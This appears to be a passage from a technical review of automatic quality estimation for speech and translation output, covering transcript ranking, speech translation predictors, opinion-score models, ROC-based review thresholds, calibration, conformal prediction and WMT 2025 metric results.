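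The main test was choosing between candidate transcripts. Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's open recogniser, produced five candidates for each recording, and the one with the lowest READ replaced Whisper's first choice. Li and colleagues did not train CosyVoice2 further on any of the eight test sets. The table shows the error rates on five of these sets. The last column shows the error rate from always picking the best candidate, which requires the correct transcript.

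| Test set | Whisper's first choice | Chosen with READ | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean (audiobooks) | 2.06% | 1.91% | 1.15% |
| VCTK-noisy (speech with added noise) | 7.41% | 7.19% | 6.14% |
| SPGISpeech (financial audio) | 4.24% | 3.33% | 2.15% |
| Switchboard (telephone calls) | 15.02% | 11.93% | 10.51% |
| TALCS (mixed Mandarin and English) | 18.94% | 14.98% | 13.07% |

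Errors fell by about 20% in relative terms on four of the eight sets and by 3% to 7% on the other four. READ achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement on Switchboard, but only about a sixth on the clean audiobooks.

Li and colleagues also used READ to combine the transcripts of four recognisers, choosing the best-matching version wherever the transcripts differed. The combination beat the best single recogniser on six of the eight sets and lost on two. When they added background noise as strong as the speech, it was better on all eight. On clean audiobooks with this much noise added, its WER was 4.87%, against 6.81% for the best recogniser and 11.53% for ROVER, an older method that combines transcripts by voting on each word.

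These results are good evidence that READ can rank transcripts of the same recording, but there is much less evidence that it can decide whether one transcript is good enough. Li and colleagues report a correlation with WER, but they calculated it from the difference between a transcript's READ and the correct transcript's READ, and an operator doesn't have the correct transcript. The raw sum also grows with the length of the recording. Noise or an unusual voice might raise it too, even for a perfect transcript.

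READ can't distinguish words that sound the same, such as "their" and "there". To allow for this, Li and colleagues take the recogniser with the best average discrepancy and multiply its discrepancy by 0.95, so a rival transcript replaces its output only if the rival's discrepancy is more than 5% lower. READ does not yet identify whether an error is a wrong, missing or extra word. When transcripts differ over a long passage, the combination method can only choose between whole sentences.

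### When the expected text is known

Sometimes the operator knows what the speaker was supposed to say, as when a child reads a prompt aloud in a reading exercise. The prompt is not a reference, because the child may misread it. For Dutch children, Lathouwers and colleagues accept a transcript without human checking if it matches the prompt exactly, because a recogniser that makes a mistake is unlikely to produce the exact prompt by accident.

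They compared several recognisers, and the best single one for this purpose was a medium-sized Whisper model they had fine-tuned on about eight hours of Dutch children's speech. They tested it on JASMIN, which consists mostly of sentences recorded with little background noise, and DART, which consists mostly of single words in noisy recordings of third-graders still learning to read. Precision is the share of accepted transcripts in which the child had read the prompt correctly, and recall is the share of correctly read prompts that the rule accepted.

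| | JASMIN | DART |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 1,550 | 2,343 |
| Accepted | 651 | 424 |
| Correctly accepted | 640 | 421 |
| Precision | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Recall | 88.9% | 32.9% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The precision on DART is surprising because the same recogniser had a WER of about 70% on a cleaned-up part of that set. A recogniser that transcribes very poorly can therefore still confirm an expected word. Bad audio mainly reduced recall, and two thirds of the correctly read prompts still needed a person to check them.

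DART is the better test of unfamiliar speakers, because the fine-tuning data came from JASMIN. Lathouwers and colleagues split JASMIN by recording, not by child, so some children were probably in both the training and the test data.

In one of the remaining errors, the prompt was *schrapen* and the child said *schrappen*, another Dutch word, but the recogniser wrote *schrapen*, so the rule accepted the recording. Accepting a recording if the output of any of three fine-tuned recognisers matched the prompt raised recall on DART to 44.4%, with a precision of 97.9%. Requiring all three to match removed every false acceptance, but recall fell to 5.2%.

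The rule can identify a correct transcript only when the speaker read the prompt correctly. On JASMIN, the recogniser transcribed 1,129 recordings perfectly, but the rule rejected 489 of them because the child had misread the prompt. The rule also cannot be applied to ordinary conversation, which has no prompt.

### Speech translation: transcribe first or score the audio

Some speech translation systems turn a recording into text in another language without an intermediate transcript. To score the translation, an operator can run a separate speech recogniser and give its transcript to a text predictor such as COMETKiwi, an approach called a cascade. The alternative is a predictor that takes the audio and the translation directly.

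Cascades are easy to build, but the text predictor treats the transcript as the true source. Han, Duh and Carpuat (2024) give an example in *SpeechQE* of a Spanish sentence about a competitor named Carpanedo, who took part in two individual races of the *campeonato* (championship). The speech translation system changed the name to "Calpaniado" and the championship to a "camp". The cascade's recogniser made the same mistakes, writing "Calpaniado" and *campamento* (camp). The faulty translation therefore matched the faulty transcript, and the cascade scored it 0.93. A metric that used the correct transcript and a reference scored it 0.61. The direct predictor scored it 0.50 and marked both mistakes as major.

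The two systems probably made the same mistakes because both were versions of Whisper. Using a recogniser from a different developer might make such misses rarer. But a faulty transcript can also lead the text predictor to flag errors that aren't there. If the translation had correctly used "championship" and only the recogniser had written *campamento*, the predictor could have marked "championship" as a mistranslation.

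Han and colleagues built their direct predictor, also called SpeechQE, from existing parts. Whisper's encoder turns the audio into vectors, a small adapter network converts these into a form that a language model can use, and TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter model for translation tasks, produces the score. Few human ratings of speech translation were available for training, so they generated more than half a million translations for each of two language directions and trained the system to predict their xCOMET scores, which were computed with references.

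The predictors were then compared with human direct assessment of English–German translations of conference talks. COMETKiwi's correlation with the human ratings was 0.580 with human transcripts and 0.486 with automatic ones. The best cascade with automatic transcripts reached 0.503, and SpeechQE, the direct method, reached 0.509. SpeechQE therefore did about as well as the best cascade, but both were well below COMETKiwi with human transcripts.

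The cascade had some advantage on unfamiliar audio. SpeechQE was trained only on Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, whereas large recognisers are trained on much more varied recordings. Han and colleagues tested both systems on Spanish–English recordings from another collection, FLEURS, using xCOMET scores instead of human ratings as the standard. A cascade using xCOMET had a correlation of 0.919, compared with 0.897 for SpeechQE. Adding FLEURS recordings to the training data raised SpeechQE's correlation to 0.906. This comparison favours the cascade because its predictor and the standard were versions of the same model. With MetricX as the standard, SpeechQE had a correlation of 0.858 and the xCOMET cascade 0.824.

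Later predictors learned at least partly from human ratings. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested predictors on about 5,560 rated translations of English conference talks into German and Chinese. Their speech recogniser had a word error rate of 24.4% on these talks. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts text and audio, on human ratings. The table gives the average Kendall's τ between the predictors' scores and the human ratings.

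| Predictor | Source it receives | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | Human transcript | 0.346 |
| COMETKiwi | Automatic transcript | 0.286 |
| SpeechQE | Audio | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio | 0.401 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni | Automatic transcript | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio and automatic transcript | 0.453 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio and human transcript | 0.499 |

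Even an imperfect transcript was more useful to this model than the audio alone, and having both was more useful than having either one. The choice of model mattered more than the choice between cascade and direct scoring.

The talks came from IWSLT, the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation, which set up a shared task on this problem in 2026. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), of Ohio State, entered a direct predictor, described in *HydraQE*, that is based on Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser with 1.7 billion parameters. The recogniser processes tokens in order and the audio comes first, so it encodes the audio without any information from the translation. They therefore added a small network that connects every token with every other.

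HydraQE has three output layers, one for each source of training scores: human ratings, MetricX-24 and xCOMET. Most of the training examples had scores only from the two metrics. Because the rated data contained too few bad translations, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier made more, for example by deleting part of a reference or swapping in an unrelated sentence. In the official test, HydraQE reached a τ of 0.291, against 0.285 for COMETKiwi, 0.227 for SpeechQE and 0.194 for BLASER 2.0, an older direct predictor.

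Krahn and Fosler-Lussier stress that HydraQE beat COMETKiwi even though COMETKiwi had human transcripts, which would be a notable result for direct scoring. However, IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* describes the supplied source text as an automatic transcript. If that was true of the test data, HydraQE beat a weaker baseline. The margin was small either way, and the test covered only English into German and Chinese.

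### What direct predictors do with the audio

The strongest argument for scoring the audio is that a transcript loses information. French, Spanish and Italian mark the speaker's gender on some words, so the right translation of an English sentence may depend on the voice. Stress, pauses and intonation can also change the meaning.

Züfle and colleagues tested quality predictors on pairs of translations in which only one fits the recording. One set of 1,612 pairs covers the speaker's gender, and another of 15,972 covers features such as stress, intonation and emotion. Guessing would give the right translation the higher score about half the time. None of the predictors did reliably better than that, including those that took the audio as input. The fine-tuned Qwen model was often far below 50%, mainly because it gave both translations the same score, which the test counts as wrong.

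To find out why, they replaced each source with one from a different sentence and measured how much the agreement with human ratings (τ) fell. COMETKiwi's τ dropped by 0.249, from 0.346, so it depends heavily on the source. Two audio versions of COMETKiwi that they had trained, with τ of 0.201 and 0.178, lost only 0.031 and 0.024, so these had learned to judge the translation almost without using the source. SpeechQE lost 0.225, so it does use the content of the speech, but it still failed on gender and prosody.

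Züfle and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors. In the audio models based on Whisper and Qwen, the vectors contained the speaker's gender, but the scores didn't depend on it. This is probably because translations in the training data rarely get bad ratings for something only audible in the voice. A direct predictor avoids the faulty transcript, but it is therefore unsuitable for checking whether a translation has the right gender.

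### Predicting listeners' opinions of synthetic speech

The usual measure for synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a recording from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers train models such as UTMOS, NISQA and SCOREQ to predict the average from the audio alone. SCOREQ starts from wav2vec2, a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. Training moves recordings with similar opinion scores closer together in the network's internal space, and the model then outputs a score on the 1–5 scale.

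Automatic predictors of speech quality are known to do worse on unfamiliar voices and systems. In the first VoiceMOS Challenge, in 2022, teams predicted listeners' scores for speech from 187 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems. Their predictions were less accurate for speakers, listeners and systems that were not in the training data. This is a serious limitation because people mostly need scores for new systems, which may have faults that no earlier system had.

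A predicted opinion score also doesn't show whether the words are right. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) studied speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings. Some systems are generative and partly re-create the speech, so their faults are like those of synthetic speech. Twenty people transcribed noisy, clean and enhanced versions of English recordings. The table shows the percentage of words they got right (100% minus the WER) and the average SCOREQ rating.

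| Version of the recordings | Words right | SCOREQ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 95.1% | 4.59 |
| Noisy, not enhanced | 85.6% | 1.91 |
| NCSN++M | 81.2% | 2.80 |
| SE-Mamba | 77.7% | 3.07 |
| StoRM | 76.7% | 3.17 |
| SB-SGMSE+ | 76.1% | 3.04 |
| SGMSE+ | 69.0% | 3.46 |

Among the five enhancement systems, SCOREQ scored SGMSE+ highest and NCSN++M lowest, but listeners understood SGMSE+ worst and NCSN++M best. SGMSE+ is fully generative, so it can produce clean-sounding speech with the wrong sounds in it, and a listener who doesn't know the original may not notice. SCOREQ's scores may still reflect how pleasant the recordings are, since de Oliveira and colleagues collected transcripts, not opinions. But an operator who used SCOREQ to choose a system for medical announcements would have chosen the least intelligible one.

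Text-to-speech operators have the text that the system was supposed to speak, so they can check the words separately by running a recogniser on the synthetic audio and comparing the transcript with that text. de Oliveira and colleagues found that the accuracy of Whisper and Parakeet, an Nvidia recogniser, ranked the versions of the recordings almost exactly as the listeners' accuracy did, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across the versions.

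The absolute numbers were less trustworthy. Parakeet got 95.0% of the words right in the noisy recordings, while people got 85.6%. A strong recogniser can work out a word from its context when the sound is poor, so a good result doesn't guarantee that people will understand the speech. Whisper sometimes repeated the same words so many times that the errors far outnumbered the words in the reference. One such loop can ruin an average, so de Oliveira and colleagues had to cap each recording's WER at 100% to get usable results.

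## How a score becomes a decision

Operators usually act on a quality score by setting a threshold. People check the segments that score below it, and the rest go out unchecked. No predictor separates good output from bad perfectly, so every threshold lets some errors through or sends some good segments to be checked. The examples below are translations, but the arithmetic is the same for transcripts.

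### Counting the mistakes

*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) counts a segment as positive if it contains an error and negative if it has none. As in a medical test, positive is the bad result. Combining these labels with a score threshold sorts segments into four groups.

| | Sent to a person | Released unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN): the reader gets the error |
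| No error | False positive (FP): a check for nothing | True negative (TN) |

Three ratios describe the result:

recall, or true positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of faulty segments that the threshold catches, and precision is the share of flagged segments that are faulty. The false positive rate is the share of clean segments that are flagged. High recall and precision can mean very little when most segments are faulty. If 68% are faulty, flagging every segment gives 100% recall and 68% precision without any predictor.

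The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN – FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every label is right, 0 if the labels are no better than chance and –1 if every label is wrong. If an operator flags every segment, the formula divides zero by zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation tasks for LLMs, follows the usual convention of setting the MCC to 0 in this case. Counting clean segments as positive, instead of those with errors, changes precision and recall but not the MCC. WMT chose the MCC for the 2026 error-free contest because one class will probably be much larger than the other.

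### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the effect of every possible threshold. Electrical engineers developed it in the 1940s. To draw one, an operator sorts a set of human-checked segments from the worst score to the best, moves the threshold through the list and plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each step. Garland and Berger illustrate this with ten invented segments scored from 0 to 100, six of them faulty.

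| Flag every score up to | Faulty segments caught | Clean segments flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 95 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 99 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three segments share the score 95, so a threshold has to flag all of them or none. Such ties are a problem with LLM judges that give whole numbers. The FACET judge has a related limit. Kim and colleagues' error-free label already requires an empty list of errors, so an operator could accept more segments by ignoring mild errors, but could not make the judge stricter without changing its prompts.

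The area under the curve (AUC) condenses the whole curve into one number, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty segment has a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. The ten invented segments form 24 such pairs. The faulty segment has the worse score in ten of them and ties in three, so the AUC is (10 + 3 × ½)/24 = 0.48. These scores are no better than guessing, which would give 0.5.

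Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so an operator can compare predictors that score on quite different scales.

### Better translators are harder to check

Garland and Berger tested the method on 1,177 Chinese–English and 460 English–German segments from WMT's 2023 contest. Annotators had marked errors in the translations under MQM. For each direction, Garland and Berger chose the systems ranked first and last by WMT and one from the middle. A segment counted as faulty if the annotator had marked anything in it, even a punctuation error. The table shows the AUC of each predictor. Random-sysname is a baseline with nearly random scores.

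| Predictor | Chinese–English: top | Middle | Bottom | English–German: top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.721 | 0.812 | 0.813 | – | – | – |
| GEMBA-MQM | – | – | – | 0.690 | 0.801 | 0.833 |
| CometKiwi | 0.657 | 0.775 | 0.794 | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.808 |
| prismSrc | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.744 | 0.641 | 0.660 | 0.719 |
| Random-sysname | 0.494 | 0.528 | 0.536 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.515 |

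Every real predictor did worst on the best translator's output. Garland and Berger suggest that better systems make subtler errors, so predictors will have to keep improving as translation does. Three translators per direction is a small sample, but the pattern held in both directions. The results were also very similar when only segments with an MQM score of –5 or worse counted as faulty, so punctuation slips probably don't explain the pattern.

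The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.03 to ±0.04 for Chinese–English and ±0.04 to ±0.08 for English–German, so the gap between GEMBA-MQM and CometKiwi on the top English–German system may be due to chance. The intervals also don't account for disagreement between annotators. Garland and Berger used one of the three sets of ratings that WMT had collected. They suggest using at least 50 faulty and 50 clean segments to get a usable curve.

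A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a better predictor for a particular job. On the bottom Chinese–English system, CometKiwi had a higher AUC than prismSrc and was better at finding the worst segments. But prismSrc was better at picking out the error-free ones, which is what a company needs if it wants to publish only the safest translations.

### A worked example

The top Chinese–English system, Lan-BridgeMT, produced 799 segments with an error and 378 without. MetricX-23-QE separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.721. An AUC alone doesn't determine the counts at a given threshold, so the example below assumes that the scores of faulty and clean segments follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The real curve may differ, particularly at its ends.

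| | Threshold that catches 90% of faulty segments | Threshold that catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty segments sent to a person | 719 | 791 |
| Clean segments sent to a person | 255 | 353 |
| Clean segments released | 123 | 25 |
| Faulty segments released | 80 | 8 |
| Share of released segments with an error | 39% | 24% |
| MCC | 0.28 | 0.16 |

A threshold that catches 90% of the errors releases 203 of the 1,177 segments, and about 80 of those still contain an error. The score does help, since 68% of a random selection would be faulty. But people have to check the other 974 segments, and the stricter threshold releases only about 33. Minor errors count here, so many of the 80 may be harmless.

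The result depends heavily on how many segments are faulty. Suppose the same ROC curve applied to 1,200 segments, of which 200 had an error. The threshold that catches 90% of the faulty segments would release about 345 segments, 20 of them (6%) faulty. An operator with a good translator would therefore be in a much better position if the curve stayed the same. Garland and Berger caution that it may not, because a better translator also makes different kinds of error, and their own results point to a lower AUC.

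### Putting a price on each mistake

If one review costs r and one missed error costs m, the expected cost of a threshold is:

cost = r × (TP + FP) + m × FN

If reviewers find and correct every error, checking a segment costs only the review, r. Releasing it unchecked costs p × m on average, where p is the probability that it contains an error and m is the cost of a missed error. Checking is therefore cheaper whenever p is greater than r/m. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, the operator should check every segment with more than a 10% chance of an error.

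The next table applies the formula to the worked example, with the cost of one review as the unit.

| Cost of a missed error | Catch 90% | Catch 99% | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 1,134 | 1,160 | 1,177 |
| 3 reviews | 1,214 | 1,168 | 1,177 |
| 10 reviews | 1,774 | 1,224 | 1,177 |

Releasing outputs automatically based on these scores saves very little. It is worthwhile only if missing an error is no worse than the work of a few reviews, which may be true of a misplaced comma but not of a wrong dose.

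Garland and Berger find the cheapest threshold on the ROC curve itself. They draw a straight line with this slope:

slope = (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative) × (number of clean segments / number of faulty segments)

Garland and Berger slide a line towards the top left corner of the ROC plot until it only just touches the curve, and the point of contact gives the threshold. The line's slope is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, multiplied by the ratio of sound to faulty segments. In their example, a false negative costs ten times as much as a false positive and one segment in six is faulty, so the slope is 1/10 × 5 = 1/2. For the Lan-BridgeMT segments, the same costs give a slope of about 0.05, and such a flat line touches the curve near its top right corner, where the threshold flags almost everything. Garland and Berger present the method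 as an approximation, since some errors do far more harm than others and the operator also has to pay for the predictor, its monitoring and staff training.

Some organisations instead start with a fixed review budget or a limit on how many faulty segments can remain. Under the worked example's assumptions, reviewing the worst-scoring half of the segments would leave about 27 faulty segments per 100, compared with 34 for a random half. To leave no more than 5 per 100, people would have to review about 86% of the segments, or 93% if they chose at random.

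*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) uses scores to direct a limited review budget to the riskiest passages in English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. It explicitly does not try to certify any translation as correct.

### Choosing a threshold that can be slightly wrong

An operator sets a threshold using past data, but the best threshold may change later. New annotators may be stricter, or a company may update its commercial judge. The Pterodactyl team faced this problem in WMT's 2026 contest, because the human ratings came from a new annotation method with almost no earlier data. WMT warned entrants not to apply its cut-off of 85 to other scores without checking.

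Garland and Berger therefore looked for a prompt with what they call a robustness plateau, a range in which small changes of threshold hardly affect the MCC, rather than the prompt with the highest MCC on earlier contests. Suppose one system has an MCC of 0.45 at a threshold of 80, but only 0.30 at 75 and 85. Another has 0.43 at 80 and 0.41 at 75 and 85. The second is safer because its MCC falls little if the ideal threshold turns out to be 77. The two systems may have almost the same AUC, as a pair in the Pterodactyl paper did, so the operator has to plot MCC against the threshold to see the difference.

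Two researchers used ROC analysis to compare prompts with CometKiwi and xCOMET, dropped those that did no better, and refined the rest. From the few with similar curves, they kept those with a broad plateau and then chose the cheapest. A broad plateau protects against a small shift in the ideal threshold, but it doesn't help if the scores rank the new segments badly. The researchers had human ratings for only two language pairs. For Northern Sámi, which neither researcher speaks, they made a substitute test set by inserting errors into 1,000 of 2,000 segments.

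### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule "check if p is greater than r/m" needs a probability, and most predictors don't provide one. A COMETKiwi score of 0.9, for example, does not mean a 90% chance that the translation is good. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses COMETKiwi to choose between two translation systems, but cautions that the absolute scores have no independent meaning.

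Calibration uses a sample that people have checked to estimate how likely a segment with a given score is to contain an error. In the simplest version, the operator groups the sample by score and counts the segments with errors in each group. If 30 of the 200 segments with scores between 0.85 and 0.90 contain an error, a new segment in that range has an estimated 15% chance of containing one. Error rates at the same score may differ between languages, and *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) sets a separate threshold for every translation direction.

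Calibration needs a graded score, and xCOMET's fixed labels (minor, major or critical) leave no threshold to adjust. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) instead uses the sum of the model's probabilities for the three labels as a score. An operator can then adjust the threshold so that the number of flagged words matches how readily a particular group of annotators marks errors. This score did better than the fixed labels on every test set.

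A predictor can also estimate how far off its own score is. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, train a COMET model with two outputs, the quality score ŷ and the expected size of its error ê. The loss is:

loss = (y – ŷ)² + β × (|y – ŷ| – ê)²

Here y is the human score and β sets the weight of the second task. A high score with a large expected error should go to a person. Predicting the error adds almost no computation and hardly affects the quality scores, but the predicted error's correlation with the true error was at most 0.23 on WMT's 2023 data. Running a model 100 times with dropout raised the correlation to 0.33 but made the quality scores worse. Neither method is a reliable way for an operator to tell which individual scores to trust.

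### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted score with an interval, and guarantees how often the interval will contain the human score. The basic version has four steps:

1. Collect n segments that people have rated and that the predictor did not learn from.
2. For each one, calculate the error |human score – predicted score|.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (1 – α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the operator accepts.
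4. For a new segment, the interval is the predicted score plus or minus that error.

With 99 rated segments and α = 10%, the interval extends on either side of the predicted score by the 90th smallest error. If that error is 22 points, a new segment with a predicted score of 75 gets an interval from 53 to 97.

If the new segment comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the predictor is poor or the errors are not normally distributed. The only condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the segments is equally likely. The coverage, the share of intervals that contain the human score, is then at least 1 – α on average, and at most 1/(n + 1) higher if there are no ties.

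A bad predictor still satisfies the guarantee, but with very wide intervals. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) applied a related method to a reference-free predictor for six language pairs. For Estonian–English, the average 90% interval covered more than half of the 0–100 scale, too wide to decide most cases.

Giovannotti's method also gives the probability that a translation falls below a chosen quality limit. It scales each error from the rated sample by how difficult the segment looks, adds the scaled errors to the new prediction, and calculates the share of results below the limit. Suppose the prediction is 70 and the limit is 60. If the human score was more than 10 points below the prediction for about a fifth of the rated segments, the probability is about 20%. An operator could use this probability in the cost rule.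 The average calibration error was between 1% and 2% for the six pairs, compared with 3% to 14% for a simpler method that assumed a normal distribution. The AUC for finding the worst tenth of translations barely changed, since better probabilities don't improve the ranking.

The guarantee of conformal prediction is also an average over all segments. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested the method on a COMET model that used references. Before the correction, some common methods gave 90% intervals that contained the human score far less often, in one case only 24% of the time. Conformal prediction brought all of them to about 90%. But coverage was under 50% for the translations an operator most needs to stop, those that people had rated at least 1.5 standard deviations below average. Calibrating separately for different quality levels helped,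 though coverage for these translations stayed far below 90%. Zerva and Martins think this is because the true quality is unknown, so the method has to choose the level from the predicted quality.

A variant called conformal risk control sets the threshold directly. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses it to decide which translations from English into formal logic to accept. The guarantee limits the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong can be much higher. In the worked example, the 80 faulty segments released are 7% of all 1,177 segments but 39% of those released. With n checked segments, the method can't certify a risk below 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 checked segments.

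Newer work applies the intervals to LLM judges. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests nine conformal methods on summarisation and reasoning tasks and suggests treating a wide interval as a sign that a person should review the case. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) builds intervals from several judges but still assumes exchangeable data.

### Why the guarantee fails on new kinds of text

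Suppose an operator calibrates on news, where 90% of the errors are within 22 points, and then starts translating contracts, where only 70% of the errors are that small. The interval stays at plus or minus 22 points because it was calculated without any ratings of contract translations, but its actual coverage falls to 70%. The operator will not notice unless people rate some of those translations.

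Even a mild mismatch between calibration and test segments can make calibration worse. Giovannotti got the good results above after shuffling the data, which made the two sets alike. With WMT's original split, the average calibration error doubled from about 1.6% to 3.2%, and the method beat the simpler one on only three of the six pairs. Both parts of that split came from the same contest, so a new domain would probably worsen the results more.

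Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how large the loss of coverage can be:

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much checked segment i counts. The distance dᵢ measures how much swapping segment i with the new segment changes the distribution of the data, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In the ordinary method every weight is 1, so if the distances average 0.2, coverage could fall from 90% to about 70%. Giving less weight to the segments that least resemble the new one, such as old ones when the texts change gradually, reduces the maximum possible drop in coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this weighting to risk control.

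Weighting reduces the effective size of the sample. If each segment counts 1% less than the one after it, even a very large sample is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted segments. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that this reduction can make coverage vary widely. The weights also have to be fixed in advance, and the operator can't measure the distances without ratings of the new texts.

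Barber and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no new ratings and gives more weight to checked segments of kinds that are more common in the new material. It works only if the same source and translation would get the same ratings in both settings, and if the operator can estimate how much more common each kind of text has become. This estimate is hard to make for whole sentences in two languages.

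## How well predictors agree with human raters in shared evaluations

The yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) is the largest test of whether quality estimation scores match human judgment. For each language pair, teams score translations from about 20 systems, and people rate the same translations. The results depend heavily on whether WMT compares whole systems or single translations.

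### Two measures of agreement

At the system level, a predictor should find the same translation systems better as the raters do. WMT measures this with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which looks at every two systems:

SPA = 1 – average of |p(raters) – p(predictor)|

Each p comes from a significance test on the scores of systems A and B. It is close to 0 if A is clearly better, close to 1 if B is clearly better, and near 0.5 if the scores don't separate them. If the human ratings give p = 0.02, a predictor with p = 0.10 for the same two systems scores 0.92, and one with p = 0.95 scores 0.07. A predictor that can't separate any systems has p near 0.5 for every pair and scores about 0.5 wherever the raters saw a clear difference, so 0.5 is roughly the score for guessing.

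At the segment level, WMT takes one source segment at a time and checks every two translations of it:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

Raters often give two translations the same score, but a predictor that outputs many decimals almost never does. The organisers therefore count any difference smaller than a set margin as a tie, and choose the margin that gives each predictor its highest accuracy. Suppose the raters give three translations 90, 90 and 70, and a predictor gives them 0.83, 0.81 and 0.60. Without a margin, the predictor gets two of the three pairs right, and with a margin of 0.05 it gets all three.

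Random guessing scores less than 0.5 on this measure because raters tie some pairs. One of WMT's baselines uses only the source, so it gives all translations of a segment the same score. Its accuracy in 2025 was 0.193, which must be the share of pairs that the raters tied. Guessing the order of every pair would get about half of the other 81% right, for an accuracy of about 0.40.

The segment-level measure still doesn't fully meet an operator's needs, because it only compares translations of the same text. A predictor could rank the translations of each paragraph perfectly and still give 0.7 to a good translation of one paragraph and 0.8 to a bad translation of another. An operator who set a release threshold between those scores would release the bad translation and hold back the good one.

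### The 2025 results

Trained predictors had done well in earlier contests. COMETKiwi won the 2022 quality estimation contest, and MetricX-24 and xCOMET, both trained on human ratings, won the 2024 metrics contest.

The 2025 contest was much harder. Lavie and colleagues went from 3 language pairs to 16, used paragraph-length segments, and had a program pick the source texts that looked most difficult to translate. People then rated only the half of the segments whose translations differed most. The 48 scoring systems included 12 general-purpose LLMs that the organisers ran with a simple scoring prompt. The table shows results for some of these systems, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references.

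| Predictor | Uses a reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| TASER, reference version | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| GEMBA-V2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free version | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER, reference-free version | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
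| Sentinel that sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| COMETKiwi (2022 version) | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest SPA of all, 0.849, without references or training on ratings, but it reached only 0.489 at the segment level. Averaging explains part of the difference, since mistakes on single segments largely cancel out over a whole test set. Ties probably explain another part, because LLM judges often give round numbers and WMT's margin can turn a difference into a tie but not a tie into a difference. Llama 4 Maverick, another of the 12 LLMs, got 0.176 at the segment level, less than it would have got by calling every pair equal.

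COMETKiwi's result is more discouraging for quality estimation. It uses both the source and the translation, but scored slightly below a sentinel that uses only the translation, which reached 0.494. A sentinel is a predictor that its developers deliberately deprive of information, to check whether a test can be passed without it. This one can assess the writing but can't detect that "fifty milligrams" should be "fifteen". Züfle and colleagues' experiment with swapped sources showed that COMETKiwi depends heavily on the source, so ignoring the source is unlikely to explain its result. More likely, it performs badly on long paragraphs written by LLMs because it was trained mostly on translations made between 2017 and 2019.

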